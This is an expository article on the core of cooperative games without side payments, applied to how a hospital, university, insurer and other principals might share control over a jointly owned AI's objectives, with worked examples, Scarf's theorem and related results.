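# Dividing influence over an AI's objectives when influence cannot be paid for: the core of games without side payments

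## What it means to divide influence over an AI's objectives

The core is a concept from cooperative game theory, which studies groups that can make binding agreements. An agreement is in the core if no group of parties could leave it and make every member of that group better off. Much of the theory assumes that the parties can even out their gains with money. Parties who must agree on the objectives of a shared AI system often cannot do this, because they are dividing influence over the system's behavior. Their case is a game without side payments, also called a game with non-transferable utility.

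Suppose a hospital, a university and an insurer jointly own an AI system that plans and runs medical projects. Each is a principal, meaning a person, firm, state or group whose wishes the shared AI should serve. The hospital wants the AI to work on treating patients, the university wants research, and the insurer wants lower costs. They can choose among five policies. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and a higher number is better for the principal who receives it.

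| Policy | Hospital | University | Insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| Research | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Cost control | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Clinical trials | 7 | 7 | 2 |
| Broad program | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The AI's behavior is the same for every principal, unlike money, which can go to one and not another. If the AI works on treatment, the insurer lives with that policy as much as the hospital does. This makes the AI's behavior a public good, the economists' term for something that everyone receives at once and in the same form.

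A concession by one principal may also be worth a different amount to another. Switching from Treatment to the Broad program lowers the hospital's payoff by 4 and raises the university's by 2 and the insurer's by 4, each on its own scale. With money, the university and the insurer could try to compensate the hospital. With only influence to offer, they can compensate it only by changing the AI's behavior again, which changes all three payoffs.

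The hospital and the insurer have money, but we assume that it cannot compensate either of them for giving up influence, perhaps because the law forbids such a payment or because a principal cares about something that no sum replaces. Smaller obstacles have a similar effect. *On Scarf's Theorem for Generalized Cooperative Games* (Bludov and Musin, 2025) gives the example of two players who work together, but only one of whom can receive the payment. If he passes part of it to the other, the bank takes a fee, so the two cannot divide a fixed total in any way they like.

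### Attainable sets, blocking and the core

A coalition is any group of one or more principals. The grand coalition consists of all the principals, sharing one AI. A coalition's attainable set contains every combination of payoffs that the coalition can secure for its members by acting on its own.

Suppose for now that principals who leave the joint project build a smaller AI of their own. Each can secure 2 alone. The hospital and the university, which have the patients and the researchers, can secure 6 each as a pair. If the insurer pairs with either of them, the two can secure only 3 each.

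A coalition blocks an outcome if it can secure something that all its members strictly prefer. For example, the hospital and the university block the Broad program, which seems like the natural compromise at 5 each, because they can leave together and get 6 each. The insurer's loss does not affect whether they can block it, since the insurer is not in their coalition.

Clinical trials, with payoffs of 7, 7 and 2, passes the same check. The hospital and the university would fall from 7 to 6 if they left together, and either would get only 3 by leaving with the insurer. The insurer would get 2 alone, the same as now, and blocking requires a strict gain. The grand coalition has no other policy that all three prefer. Each of the other three policies gives at least one principal a payoff of 1, and that principal can do better alone. Clinical trials is therefore the only one of the five policies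 in the core.

The insurer gets no more from this agreement than it could have had by itself. The core tests only whether an outcome is stable, and a stable outcome can be very lopsided. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which maps ideas from game theory onto reinforcement learning, works through a three-agent game whose only core outcome is (0, 0, 1). In the same game, the Shapley value, a rule that gives each agent its average contribution, is (1/6, 1/6, 2/3). The results differ because the core depends on what each agent can insist on.

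In symbols, let N = {1, 2, 3} be the set of principals and let x = (x₁, x₂, x₃) list their payoffs. For a coalition S, write V(S) for its attainable set. With the hospital as 1 and the university as 2, the example has

V({1, 2}) = {(y₁, y₂) : y₁ ≤ 6 and y₂ ≤ 6}.

The inequalities reflect a standard convention that a coalition able to secure some payoffs can also secure lower ones. Then:

- S blocks x if some y in V(S) has yᵢ > xᵢ for every i in S.
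- The core is the set of all x in V(N) that no coalition S blocks.

The simpler theory assumes transferable utility (TU), which means that a coalition S gains a single sum, v(S), that its members can divide in any way. An outcome x is in the core of a TU game if the payoffs of all principals add up to v(N) and the payoffs within each coalition S add up to at least v(S). In games with non-transferable utility (NTU), the whole set V(S) of possible payoff combinations replaces the single sum. Bludov and Musin note that TU games are the special case in which V(S) contains every payoff combination whose total is at most v(S).

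To decide whether a coalition blocks an agreement in an NTU game, we compare each member's payoff under the agreement with the same member's payoff after leaving, and never add different principals' payoffs together. Multiplying all the insurer's payoffs by a hundred would therefore not change which coalitions block which policies. This is convenient for a shared AI, since nobody has to decide how much research a given amount of patient care is worth.

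### What a coalition can do if it leaves

The definitions do not specify what V(S) contains. Aumann (1961), in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*, requires that a coalition "can actually achieve" the payoffs for which it would leave, and notes that this phrase has more than one interpretation. For a shared AI it has at least four, and the same five policies fare differently under each.

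**Building another AI.** This is the reading used so far, and the result depends on how good the other AI would be. If the hospital and the university could secure only 4 each from their own system, they would no longer block the Broad program, and the core would contain both it and Clinical trials. The principals left behind may also react in ways that help or harm those who leave, so a full model has to include their reactions.

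**Taking a share of the joint AI's effort.** In this case, a coalition of two of the three principals may direct two thirds of the AI's effort. Suppose that payoffs shrink in proportion and that principals who leave ignore any benefit from the remaining effort. The insurer alone can put its third into cost control and get 3, so it blocks Clinical trials, where it gets 2. The hospital and the university can put their two thirds into clinical trials and get about 4.7 each, less than the 5 each gets under the Broad program. Of the five policies, only the Broad program is now in the core.

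A right to take one's share does not guarantee that a stable agreement exists. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* (2025) has an example in which three players each bring one unit of budget and some players dislike some of the goods. Players 1 and 2 can leave with their two units and secure 4/3 each, so a stable agreement has to give at least one of them that much. Every agreement that does so leaves player 3 with 0 or less, but player 3 can get 1/3 alone, so the core is empty.

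**Outvoting the rest.** If any two principals can set the policy of the joint AI, a pair that leaves the agreement takes control of the AI. The hospital and the university block the Broad program by voting for Clinical trials. No pair can then agree on something better, because the hospital would gain only from Treatment and the university only from Research, and each of those policies makes the other two principals worse off. Clinical trials is again the only policy in the core, but for a different reason than before. The insurer cannot leave on its own under this rule, so it would have to accept a payoff of 2 even if it could have built something worth more by itself.

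**Withdrawing consent.** Suppose a coalition can only stop the project, and every principal gets 1 if it does. All five policies are then in the core, because each gives every principal at least 1 and no policy is better than another for all three principals.

With so many stable outcomes, the principals need a further rule to choose among them. This is the bargaining problem, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* describes as the non-transferable counterpart of dividing a sum. John Nash's solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. Among the five policies, the Broad program has the largest product, 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, compared with 6 × 6 × 1 = 36 for Clinical trials. But the product does not reflect what a pair could do by itself, so under the original assumptions about rival systems, the hospital and the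 university would reject this solution.

Defining the core so that every coalition, even a single principal, can choose any policy for the joint AI does not work, because the core is then empty unless one policy is a favorite of all the principals. Let mᵢ be the highest payoff that any policy gives principal i. If an outcome x gives principal i a payoff xᵢ below mᵢ, principal i blocks x by choosing its own favorite policy. An outcome can therefore be in the core only if xᵢ = mᵢ for every principal. In the example, this requires payoffs of (9, 9, 9), which no policy provides.

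The core is empty here because the model's definition gives the hospital and the insurer each the power to impose their favorite, though they cannot both do so on one AI. It would be empty even if the principals differed only slightly. Aumann excludes such games by requiring that two coalitions with no common members be able to secure together whatever they can secure separately. Majority voting avoids the conflict because any two majorities share a member.

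### Where the concept comes from

The idea is older than game theory. In *Mathematical Psychics*, Edgeworth (1881) studied traders who can abandon their contracts for better ones. He called a contract a settlement if no change to it would have the consent of all its parties, and a final settlement if, in addition, no new contract among the competitors could upset it. He argued that contract without competition is indeterminate, because many settlements are possible and the theory does not determine which one the parties reach. This is true of the shared AI under a pure right of refusal. Edgeworth also found that when three people contract over two variables, their settlements fill a triangle with curved sides. He remarked that some of his reasoning about the commercial struggle for wealth also applied to the political struggle for power.

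The modern concept of the core took shape at Princeton in the early 1950s. Gordon (2000), in *Contextualizing “Edgeworth Market Games”*, traces it to Donald Gillies's 1953 doctoral dissertation and Lloyd Shapley's lectures that year. Martin Shubik, the one member of their circle expected to know some economics, observed that Edgeworth already had essentially the same idea. Shubik's 1959 paper showed how the core of a market game corresponds to Edgeworth's set of settlements.

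Gillies's definition covered only games with side payments. Aumann and Peleg (1960), in *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments*, extended the theory to games in which players cannot pay each other, and Aumann's paper of the following year worked out the core for such games. That paper's main step was to replace the number that describes a coalition's strength with a set of payoff combinations. It left open when such a core is nonempty. Scarf (1967), in *The Core of an N Person Game*, gave the best-known answer by proving that the core is nonempty whenever the game meets a condition called balancedness.

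### The core in work on AI

Machine learning researchers mostly use the core for purposes other than dividing influence over an AI's objectives. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) describes explaining model predictions as a prominent application of cooperative game theory. In that application, the "players" can be the inputs to a model, and the researcher divides credit for a result among them as if it were a sum of money.

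A few works come closer. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) applies the core to a compromise among agents who have different values and cannot communicate, and shows that Nash's bargaining solution can fall outside the core. *Policy Aggregation* (2024) studies how to choose one policy for several parties, and adapts a rule that lets any given percentage of the parties veto the same percentage of the alternatives. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) draws on proportional representation in voting, and proposes that influence be proportional to population when developers train a model on human preferences.

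The most direct application is probably *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025), in which several people share a language model's policy for writing a statement on their behalf. The paper tests three policies on a small artificial example with three possible tokens at each of four steps. No coalition could block the policy that maximizes the product of the agents' utilities, however polarized the agents were. Coalitions could block the random policy and the policy that maximizes the sum of utilities, and both became easier to block as polarization grew.

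That test used simulated agents and four-token texts. No published work appears to apply the core to the actual control of a frontier system, one of the most capable AI systems of its time. Doing so would require estimates of what each owner, government or group of users could secure by leaving, and these are hard to obtain.

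## The same three principals with and without side payments

Side payments make agreement easier in some games because they give principals one more thing to offer each other. In other games they leave no stable agreement, because a group that wants to leave can use them too.

Two small games with invented numbers illustrate both effects. In each, three principals, A, B and C, share an AI. Any two of them could leave and build another AI together, and a principal who leaves alone gets 0.

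### Game 1: payments make the agreement unstable

In game 1, the shared AI is worth 1 to each principal. A pair's own AI would be worth 3 to one member and nothing to the other.

| Who builds the AI | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 0 | – |
| B and C | – | 3 | 0 |
| C and A | 0 | – | 3 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose first that the principals cannot pay each other. A would like to leave with B and get 3, but B would fall from 1 to 0 and refuses. C refuses B for the same reason, and A refuses C. Nobody gains by leaving alone either, so no coalition blocks (1, 1, 1), and it is in the core. (The three could also agree to run one pair's project and leave the third principal with 0. Adding these options would not make (1, 1, 1) unstable.)

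Now suppose the principals can pay each other, and one unit of payoff is worth one unit of money to each of them. A and B can leave, build the AI that is worth 3 to A, and have A pay B 1.5. Each gets 1.5 instead of 1, so they block (1, 1, 1).

Dividing the shared AI's total value of 3 differently does not help. A and B will leave unless they get 3 between them, which leaves C with 0. B and C also need 3 between them, as do A and C. Since C has 0, A and B would each have to get all 3, which is impossible, so the core is empty.

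A voting example in Kaneko and Wooders's *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games* has the same feature. Three people choose between two alternatives, x and y, by majority. Persons 1 and 2 each get 10 from x and nothing from y, while person 3 gets 15 from y and nothing from x. Without payments, persons 1 and 2 vote for x and neither has a reason to switch. With payments, person 3 can pay 12 to person 1 to vote for y and keep 3. Person 2 now has nothing and can win person 1 back by paying 3, which leaves person 1 with 13 and person 2 with 7. Person 3 can then outbid person 1 for person 2's vote, and the bidding never reaches a stable outcome.

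### Game 2: payments create a stable agreement

In game 2, A and B can leave together and get 2 for A and 1 for B. B and C can get 2 for B and 1 for C, and C and A can get 2 for C and 1 for A. The grand coalition can give 6 to any one principal and 0 to the other two, or it can choose any pair's outcome and give 0 to the third.

Without payments, some pair blocks each of these six options:

| Payoffs of A, B and C | Blocking pair | Pair's payoffs now | Pair's payoffs after leaving |
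|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 0, 0) | B and C | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| (0, 6, 0) | C and A | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| (0, 0, 6) | A and B | 0 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| (2, 1, 0) | B and C | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| (0, 2, 1) | C and A | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 |
| (1, 0, 2) | A and B | 1 and 0 | 2 and 1 |

The core is therefore empty. With payments, the principals can choose (6, 0, 0) and have A pay 2 to each of the others, so that everyone gets 2. Any two of them then have 4 in total, more than the 3 they could get by leaving, and the agreement is stable. The core contains every division of the 6 in which nobody gets more than 3 or less than 0. (A lottery that gives each principal an equal chance of the 6 also has an expected payoff of 2 for everyone, as the next section discusses.)

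Payments help here because the joint project is worth much more than any pair's project. Conitzer and Sandholm use the same cycle of three pairs in *Complexity of Determining Nonemptiness of the Core* but leave out the options worth 6. The grand coalition can then do no better than a pair, and the core is empty both with and without payments.

### The Bondareva–Shapley theorem

When principals can make payments, a short calculation is enough to tell the two games apart. With v(AB) for the total that A and B can get by leaving and v(N) for the value of the joint project, the core conditions from the previous section become

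- x_A + x_B + x_C = v(N),
- x_A + x_B ≥ v(AB), x_B + x_C ≥ v(BC) and x_C + x_A ≥ v(CA),
- x_A, x_B and x_C are each at least 0, the payoff from leaving alone.

Adding the three inequalities for pairs counts each principal twice, so the core can be nonempty only if half the sum of the pairs' values, (v(AB) + v(BC) + v(CA))/2, is at most v(N). In both games, half of 3 + 3 + 3 is 4.5. The joint project is worth 3 in game 1, so the core is empty, and 6 in game 2, which passes the test. The voting example fails the test because half of 20 + 15 + 15 is 25 and the best alternative is worth 20 in total.

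The general version of this test uses balanced families. A family of coalitions is balanced if the coalitions can be given nonnegative weights such that, for each principal, the weights of the coalitions containing it add up to 1. The three pairs are balanced with weights of 1/2, because every principal belongs to two of them. Bludov and Musin take an interpretation of the weights from the economist Vladimir Danilov. Each principal splits one unit of time among the coalitions it belongs to, and a coalition's weight is how long it operates, which requires all its members to give it that much time.

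The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that a game with transferable utility has a nonempty core if and only if every balanced family satisfies

Σ λ_S v(S) ≤ v(N),

where λ_S is the weight of coalition S and the sum runs over the coalitions in the family. So the core is nonempty exactly when the principals could not produce more in total by splitting their time among smaller coalitions. Olga Bondareva published the theorem in 1963, and Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, arrived at it independently.

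With three principals, we only need to check the three pairs and the ways of splitting the principals into separate groups. In game 2, a pair and a lone principal produce 3 + 0 = 3, and three lone principals produce 0. Both totals are below 6, so the theorem confirms that the core is nonempty.

One direction of the proof repeats the addition above with general weights. If x is in the core, then for each coalition S, v(S) is at most the sum of the payoffs to the members of S. When we multiply each of these inequalities by the weight of S and add them up, each principal's payoff is counted exactly once, because the weights of the coalitions containing that principal add up to 1. The weighted sum of the values v(S) is therefore at most v(N).

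The other direction uses linear programming duality, which Bondareva used to derive the theorem. By duality, the smallest total that would satisfy every coalition equals the largest weighted sum that any balanced family of those coalitions can reach. In both games this total is 4.5, which the principals could divide as 1.5 each. Game 1 falls short by 1.5, so an outside funder could make it stable by adding 1.5 to the joint project on the condition that all three principals stay.

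The theorem carries over only partly to games without side payments. Bludov and Musin note that some of these games have a nonempty core even though they fail Scarf's version of the condition.

### Who is able to make payments

The two games have different outcomes because side payments expand what every coalition can do, including the grand coalition. They make both staying in the grand coalition and leaving it more attractive, and either effect can be larger.

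Sometimes only one group can make payments. Conitzer and Sandholm consider games in which only the grand coalition can transfer utility, because a market institution enforces payments and would collapse if some agents broke away. A consortium that owns an AI might be in this position if its members trust its contracts but could not enforce a contract among defectors. Applying this idea to the two games gives four cases:

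| Who can make payments | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | (1, 1, 1) is stable | No stable agreement |
| Everybody | No stable agreement | (2, 2, 2) is stable |
| Only the grand coalition | (1, 1, 1) is stable | (2, 2, 2) is stable |
| Only pairs that leave | No stable agreement | No stable agreement |

If only the grand coalition can make payments, both games have a stable agreement. More generally, payments inside the grand coalition cannot turn a game with a stable agreement into one without, because they add to what the coalition can offer without giving anyone a better reason to leave. Payments among defectors only add ways to block an agreement.

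A loss from leaving can also keep the principals in the agreement. If each principal in game 1 loses 0.5 by leaving, a pair that splits its 3 equally gets 1 each, the same as under the agreement, so (1, 1, 1) is stable even when everybody can pay.

### Linear production games

The same comparison can be made in a larger class of games, called linear production games, in which players pool resources such as budget or labor to produce goods. In the original version, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1975, they sell the goods and divide the money. Owen showed that the core of such a game is never empty and that linear programming finds a point in it. The solution assigns a price to each resource, and each player is paid the value of its resources at these prices. *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* identifies a class of network problems in which every point in the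 core comes from such prices.

*Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* covers the case without side payments. The goods are public, and each player values them differently. The core is still nonempty if no player dislikes any of the goods, because players then lose nothing when others add goods to the joint plan. If some players dislike a good, the core is no longer guaranteed to be nonempty.

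This happens in the previous section's example of an empty core, where three players each have one unit of budget. Each unit of good 1 gives players 1 and 2 a gain of 2/3 each and player 3 a loss of 2/3, while each unit of good 2 gives all three a gain of 1/3. Any plan with enough of good 1 to keep players 1 and 2 from leaving therefore makes player 3 leave.

Payments would solve this. The three could spend everything on good 2, which gives each of them 1, and player 3 could pay 1/3 to each of the others. The payoffs would be 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3, and no coalition could improve on them. But if players 1 and 2 valued good 1 even slightly more, player 3 could not afford to match what they would get by leaving, and the core would be empty with payments too.

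A small subsidy would also make a stable agreement possible, without any payments between players. The paper mentions adding to the grand coalition's budget as a way to encourage cooperation, and in this example an extra quarter of a unit is enough. The players would spend 0.75 on good 1 and 2.5 on good 2, for the same payoffs of 4/3, 4/3 and 1/3.

Without payments or subsidies, an agency that wants to keep a group from leaving has to change what it produces. The paper studies this with data from Chicago, treating the city's 77 community areas as players that could break away and run their own buses. The first plan maximized the utility of the worst-served area. An algorithm then repeatedly searched for coalitions that could block the current plan and improved service for at least some of their members. The utility of the worst-served area fell as the plan was revised. After 100 rounds, the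 algorithm was still finding coalitions whose members could all increase their utility by about half, so the plans were not yet in the core, although the theory guarantees that the core is nonempty in this model.

### What could serve as payment for influence over an AI

The owners of an AI might try to compensate each other with cash, computing power or concessions on other issues. Companies already trade these things in agreements about AI. In April 2026, Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models. In exchange, Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of revenue on the products it resells, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). Microsoft (2026) also announced that it would keep a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's technology through 2032 and that OpenAI's products would normally ship first on Microsoft's cloud.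 These terms cover rights to sell, use and host the models, and a say in what an AI pursues may be harder to price.

Kaneko and Wooders point out that the usual theory makes two separate assumptions about money. The first is that the rules allow payments, though voting rules often do not. For example, a government agency with a seat on an AI's board might have no legal way to sell its vote. The second is that a principal's utility is the value of the outcome plus the money it receives, so the amount it would pay for a change does not depend on its wealth. This is a reasonable approximation when payments are small compared with the principal's income.

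Assuming that principals can make whatever side payments they need is a poor approximation when the stakes are large. In game 2, a principal who gets 6 from the AI has to pay at least 3 to make the agreement stable. A principal who values the AI's work at 6 but has only 2 to spend cannot do this.

Large AI agreements already involve huge amounts of computing power. According to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*, OpenAI expanded its $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud division by $100 billion over eight years. But an hour of computing time may be worth much more to a research university than to an insurer, so it can lose value when transferred.

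In game 1, this loss can protect the agreement. A can give up at most 2 of its 3 before leaving stops being worthwhile, and B needs more than 1 to leave with A, so they have no reason to leave if B receives half or less of the value A gives up. In game 2, the same loss makes it harder to compensate the others. If A gives up 4 of its 6 and half the value disappears, B and C get 1 each. They could do better by leaving together, which gives B 2 and C 1, and having B pass a little to C. A principal could also use the computing power it receives to build a rival AI, so a payment meant to keep it in the agreement would make leaving more attractive.

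Principals who cannot pay each other can sometimes offer concessions on other issues instead. A hospital might give a university access to medical records in return for more influence over their shared AI. This works only if the university wants the records. If the hospital needs to compensate an insurer instead, it may have nothing the insurer wants, whereas it could pay anyone in cash. Concessions also tend to come in large units. A license is either exclusive or not, so a principal may have to choose between offering too little and giving away more than the agreement is worth to it.

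The principals can still look for new things to trade. *Linear Production Games with Non-transferable Utilities* suggests that when the core is empty, negotiators might bring in other players, goods or resources. Its algorithm can help by finding a small set of requirements that cannot all be met at once. In the three-player example, these are the limited budget, player 3's demand for at least 1/3, and the unit of good 1 needed to keep players 1 and 2. A useful concession would have to relax at least one of these requirements.

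## Three breakaway pairs and Scarf's theorem

To keep A and B from leaving in game 2, an agreement must give A at least 2 or B at least 1. To keep B and C, it must give B at least 2 or C at least 1, and to keep C and A, it must give C at least 2 or A at least 1. Payoffs of (1, 1, 1) would meet all three requirements, but the grand coalition cannot provide them because each of its options leaves someone with 0.

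Scarf's theorem turns this observation into a general test. The test uses the balanced families of the previous section, in which the weights of the coalitions containing any given principal add up to 1.

### Balanced games

A coalition can attain a list of payoffs for all three principals if it can secure its own members' payoffs in that list. A and B together can therefore attain (1, 1, 1), whatever C actually gets. A game is balanced if the grand coalition can attain every list of payoffs that all the coalitions in some balanced family can attain.

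We only need to check the minimal families, which stop being balanced if we remove any coalition. Shapley (1972), in *On Balanced Games Without Side Payments*, notes that a minimal family never has more coalitions than there are players, and that its weights are unique. Three principals have six minimal families:

| Minimal balanced family | Weights | Highest payoffs that all its coalitions can attain in game 2 | Can the grand coalition attain them? |
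|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 | Any of its own options | Yes |
| A, B, C | 1 each | (0, 0, 0) | Yes |
| AB, C | 1 each | (2, 1, 0) | Yes |
| BC, A | 1 each | (0, 2, 1) | Yes |
| CA, B | 1 each | (1, 0, 2) | Yes |
| AB, BC, CA | 1/2 each | (1, 1, 1) | No |

Game 2 fails only in the last row. Scarf proved in 1967 that every balanced game has a nonempty core, as long as the attainable sets meet a few technical conditions. In Bludov and Musin's version, these are:

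- Each attainable set is closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary. It is also nonempty and does not contain every conceivable payoff.
- A coalition that can attain some payoffs can also attain lower ones.
- Among the payoffs that give every member at least what it can get alone, a coalition's attainable payoffs are bounded.

The first condition rules out, for example, a joint AI that can bring everyone as close to 10 as they like without ever reaching 10. With such an AI, any agreement could be improved. The attainable sets can have any shape that meets these conditions.

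### Lotteries and taking turns

Now suppose the principals can choose an AI at random. If they choose each of the three lopsided AIs with probability 1/3, every principal has a 1/3 chance of getting 6, which gives an expected payoff of 2. By changing the probabilities, the grand coalition can divide an expected total of 6 in any way that gives nobody less than 0. It can therefore give every principal more than they get in (1, 1, 1), so the game is now balanced.

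The equal lottery is in the core because no pair can offer both its members more than 2. Some unequal lotteries are too. If A's favorite AI has probability 2/3 and the others 1/6 each, the expected payoffs are (4, 1, 1). B and C cannot both gain by leaving, since C would still get only 1. With side payments they would leave, because together they could get 3 instead of 2.

A lottery can even produce a stable agreement where payments cannot. Without the options worth 6, the grand coalition can only run one of the pairs' projects, so, as we saw, the core is empty with or without payments. But an equal lottery over these three projects gives everyone an expected payoff of 1, and no pair can give both its members more. A small change in the payoffs can empty the core again. If each pair could get 2 and 1.1 by leaving, the lottery would give each principal only about 1.03, so both members of a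 pair would gain by leaving.

Only the order of a principal's payoffs matters until we allow lotteries. A payoff of 6 then has to mean that the principal values a one-third chance of it, and otherwise 0, as much as a certain payoff of 2.

The principals must also commit to the lottery before the draw. If A wins, B and C get nothing from the joint AI and would rather leave and get 2 and 1. The lottery therefore works only if the losers cannot leave afterwards, or if leaving would by then be worse for them than staying.

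Taking turns requires less commitment. If payoffs build up in proportion to time and each principal controls the AI for a third of the time, everyone again gets 2. But if each principal takes one long turn and C goes last, A and B gain nothing more by staying once their turns are over, and they can get 2/3 and 1/3 by running their own AI during C's turn. Short, repeated turns reduce the incentive to leave because everyone still has most of their gains ahead of them. They work only if the principals can change the AI's objectives often and easily.

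### Scarf's lemma

Scarf's proof first shows that there are payoffs that no coalition can improve on and that every coalition in some balanced family can attain. Such payoffs exist even when the core is empty. The proof uses balancedness only at the end, to show that the grand coalition can attain them too.

The central step is a lemma about finite lists of options. It uses two matrices, each with a row for every principal and a column for every option. In game 2, the options are staying alone or joining one of the three pairs. (We can leave out the grand coalition's options here, since none of them gives all three principals more than the payoffs we will find.)

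The first matrix records who belongs to each coalition:

| | A | B | C | AB | BC | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second matrix records their payoffs. For principals outside the coalition, it contains a number M that is larger than any payoff:

| | A | B | C | AB | BC | CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
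| A | 0 | M | M | 2 | M | 1 |
| B | M | 0 | M | 1 | 2 | M |
| C | M | M | 0 | M | 1 | 2 |

We also leave out any option that gives a member less than it could get alone. The lemma then states that we can give the columns nonnegative weights with two properties:

1. In each row of the first matrix, the weights of the columns containing a 1 add up to 1.
2. Let uᵢ be the smallest entry in row i of the second matrix among the columns with positive weight. Then every column of that matrix, whatever its weight, has an entry in some row i that is at most uᵢ.

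The first property makes the chosen coalitions a balanced family. Each of them can attain the payoffs u, because every member gets at least its row's minimum. By the second property, no option on the list gives all its members more than u, since the large number M ensures that the entry that doesn't exceed u belongs to a member of the coalition.

Each of the three pairs has weight 1/2. The row minima are 1 for A (from CA), 1 for B (from AB) and 1 for C (from BC), so u = (1, 1, 1). Each pair has a member who would get only 1 by leaving, and a principal who leaves alone gets 0.

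### Following the path

Scarf's proof also shows how to find the weights. The method keeps track of two sets of three columns. The weights on the first set satisfy property 1, and the row minima of the second set satisfy property 2. The two sets differ by one column at the start, and the method replaces one column at a time until the sets are the same.

| Step | Columns for the weights | Their weights | Columns for the payoffs | Row minima |
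|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, B, C | 1, 1, 1 | B, C, BC | (M, 0, 0) |
| 1 | A, B, BC | 1, 0, 1 | B, BC, AB | (2, 0, 1) |
| 2 | A, AB, BC | 1, 0, 1 | AB, BC, CA | (1, 1, 1) |
| 3 | AB, BC, CA | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | AB, BC, CA | (1, 1, 1) |

At the start, BC is in the second set but not the first. Raising its weight makes the weights of B alone and C alone reach 0 together. We break the tie by requiring B's weights to add up to slightly more than 1, so C reaches 0 first and leaves the first set. We then remove C from the second set as well, and AB is the only new column that restores property 2. AB then replaces B in the first set, and CA replaces B in the second. Finally, CA replaces A in the first set, and the two sets match.

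The method never returns to an earlier position. Every intermediate position allows exactly two exchanges, one of which leads back to the previous position, and the starting position allows only one. Since there are finitely many positions, the method has to end, and it can end only when the two sets are the same. This may take very many steps in a large game. Bludov and Musin trace the method to the Lemke–Howson procedure, which finds equilibria in two-player games in a similar way.

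### From finite lists to general sets

A coalition may have infinitely many options, such as every way of dividing an AI's effort. So we approximate each attainable set by a finite list of payoffs, apply the lemma, and repeat with longer and longer lists.

Each list gives a balanced family and payoffs u. There are only finitely many families, so infinitely many lists give the same one. The payoffs are bounded, so we can pick a sequence of these lists whose payoffs approach a limit. Every coalition in the family can attain the limit because the attainable sets are closed. No coalition can improve on it. If one could, a long enough list would contain an option that gave every member of that coalition more than the payoffs from the lemma, which is impossible. If the game is balanced, the grand coalition can attain the limit, so the limit is in the core.

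Bludov and Musin call the set of such limits the fractional core, and note that it is nonempty in every game of this kind. In one of their examples, all payoffs are losses. The three pairs lose 22, 28 and 32, but all three players together lose 100, so the core is empty. Losses of 9, 13 and 19 are in the fractional core. No pair can reduce its members' combined loss by leaving, and players who left alone would lose more (10, 15 and 20 respectively). The players can achieve these losses by splitting their time equally between their two pairs and never working as a group of three.

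For a shared AI, this means that when the core is empty, the principals could still settle on a set of overlapping projects. In game 2, each pair would run its own AI half the time, and each principal would get at least 1 from both of its partnerships. But they would have to give up the single AI for everyone.

### Shapley's proof

Shapley found a more geometric proof. It uses a triangle with one corner for each of the players A, B and C, in which each point stands for a different set of starting payoffs. Player A starts far below the others at corner A, and all three start equally low at the center. From each point, we raise everyone's payoff by the same amount until no coalition can attain the payoffs for its members. We then label the point with the last coalition that could, or with several coalitions if they tie.

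Along the edge between A and B, at least one of these two starts far behind C. That principal can always reach the payoff it can get alone, and by then C's payoff is higher than any coalition including C could provide. Points on this edge can therefore only be labeled A, B or AB. The same reasoning applies to the other edges and to the corners.

Shapley proved that whenever labels follow this rule and each label's region includes its boundary, some point has all the labels of a balanced family. This is the K-K-M-S theorem, named after Knaster, Kuratowski, Mazurkiewicz and Shapley. At such a point, every coalition in the family can attain the final payoffs, and no coalition can improve on them for all its members, because a coalition that could would have lasted longer. The core is nonempty if the grand coalition can attain these payoffs too. In game 2, the point is the center of the triangle,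 where all three pairs last until (1, 1, 1).

To find the point, Shapley divides the triangle into small cells and follows a path from cell to neighboring cell, much as Scarf's method exchanges columns. He notes that the path reaches one solution but may miss others, because other cells can completely surround them. This matters to principals who want to compare several stable agreements.

### Games that fail the condition but have a core

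Scarf's condition is sufficient for a nonempty core but not necessary. Suppose the principals in game 2 cannot use lotteries, but they discover another policy for the joint AI that is worth 2 to A, 2 to B and 0 to C. No coalition blocks this policy, because neither A nor B can get more than 2 by leaving, and C gets 0 alone. The core is now nonempty, but the grand coalition still cannot attain (1, 1, 1), so the game is not balanced.

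Louis Billera published a more flexible condition in 1970. In Scarf's version, all members of a coalition count equally. Billera allows them to have different shares, which we choose in advance for each coalition. A family is then balanced if we can weight its coalitions so that each player's weighted shares add up to that player's share in the grand coalition. If the game meets the condition for some choice of shares, its core is nonempty.

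This works for the example. Let each principal have a share of 1/3 in the grand coalition, A and B 1/2 each in their pair, and C 1/4 in each of its pairs. The pairs alone cannot bring C's share up to 1/3, so every balanced family must include either C alone or the grand coalition. If the family includes C alone, C's payoff is at most 0. No smaller coalition gives A or B more than 2, so the new policy provides at least as much as any payoffs the family can attain.

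Some games with a core fail the test for every choice of shares. Predtetchinski and Herings discuss an example from Billera's paper in *A necessary and sufficient condition for non-emptiness of the core* (2004). Players 1 and 2 can divide a total of 2 freely if they leave together, and any other group that leaves gets 0 for each member. The grand coalition can offer at most (1, 1, 0), which is the only outcome in the core.

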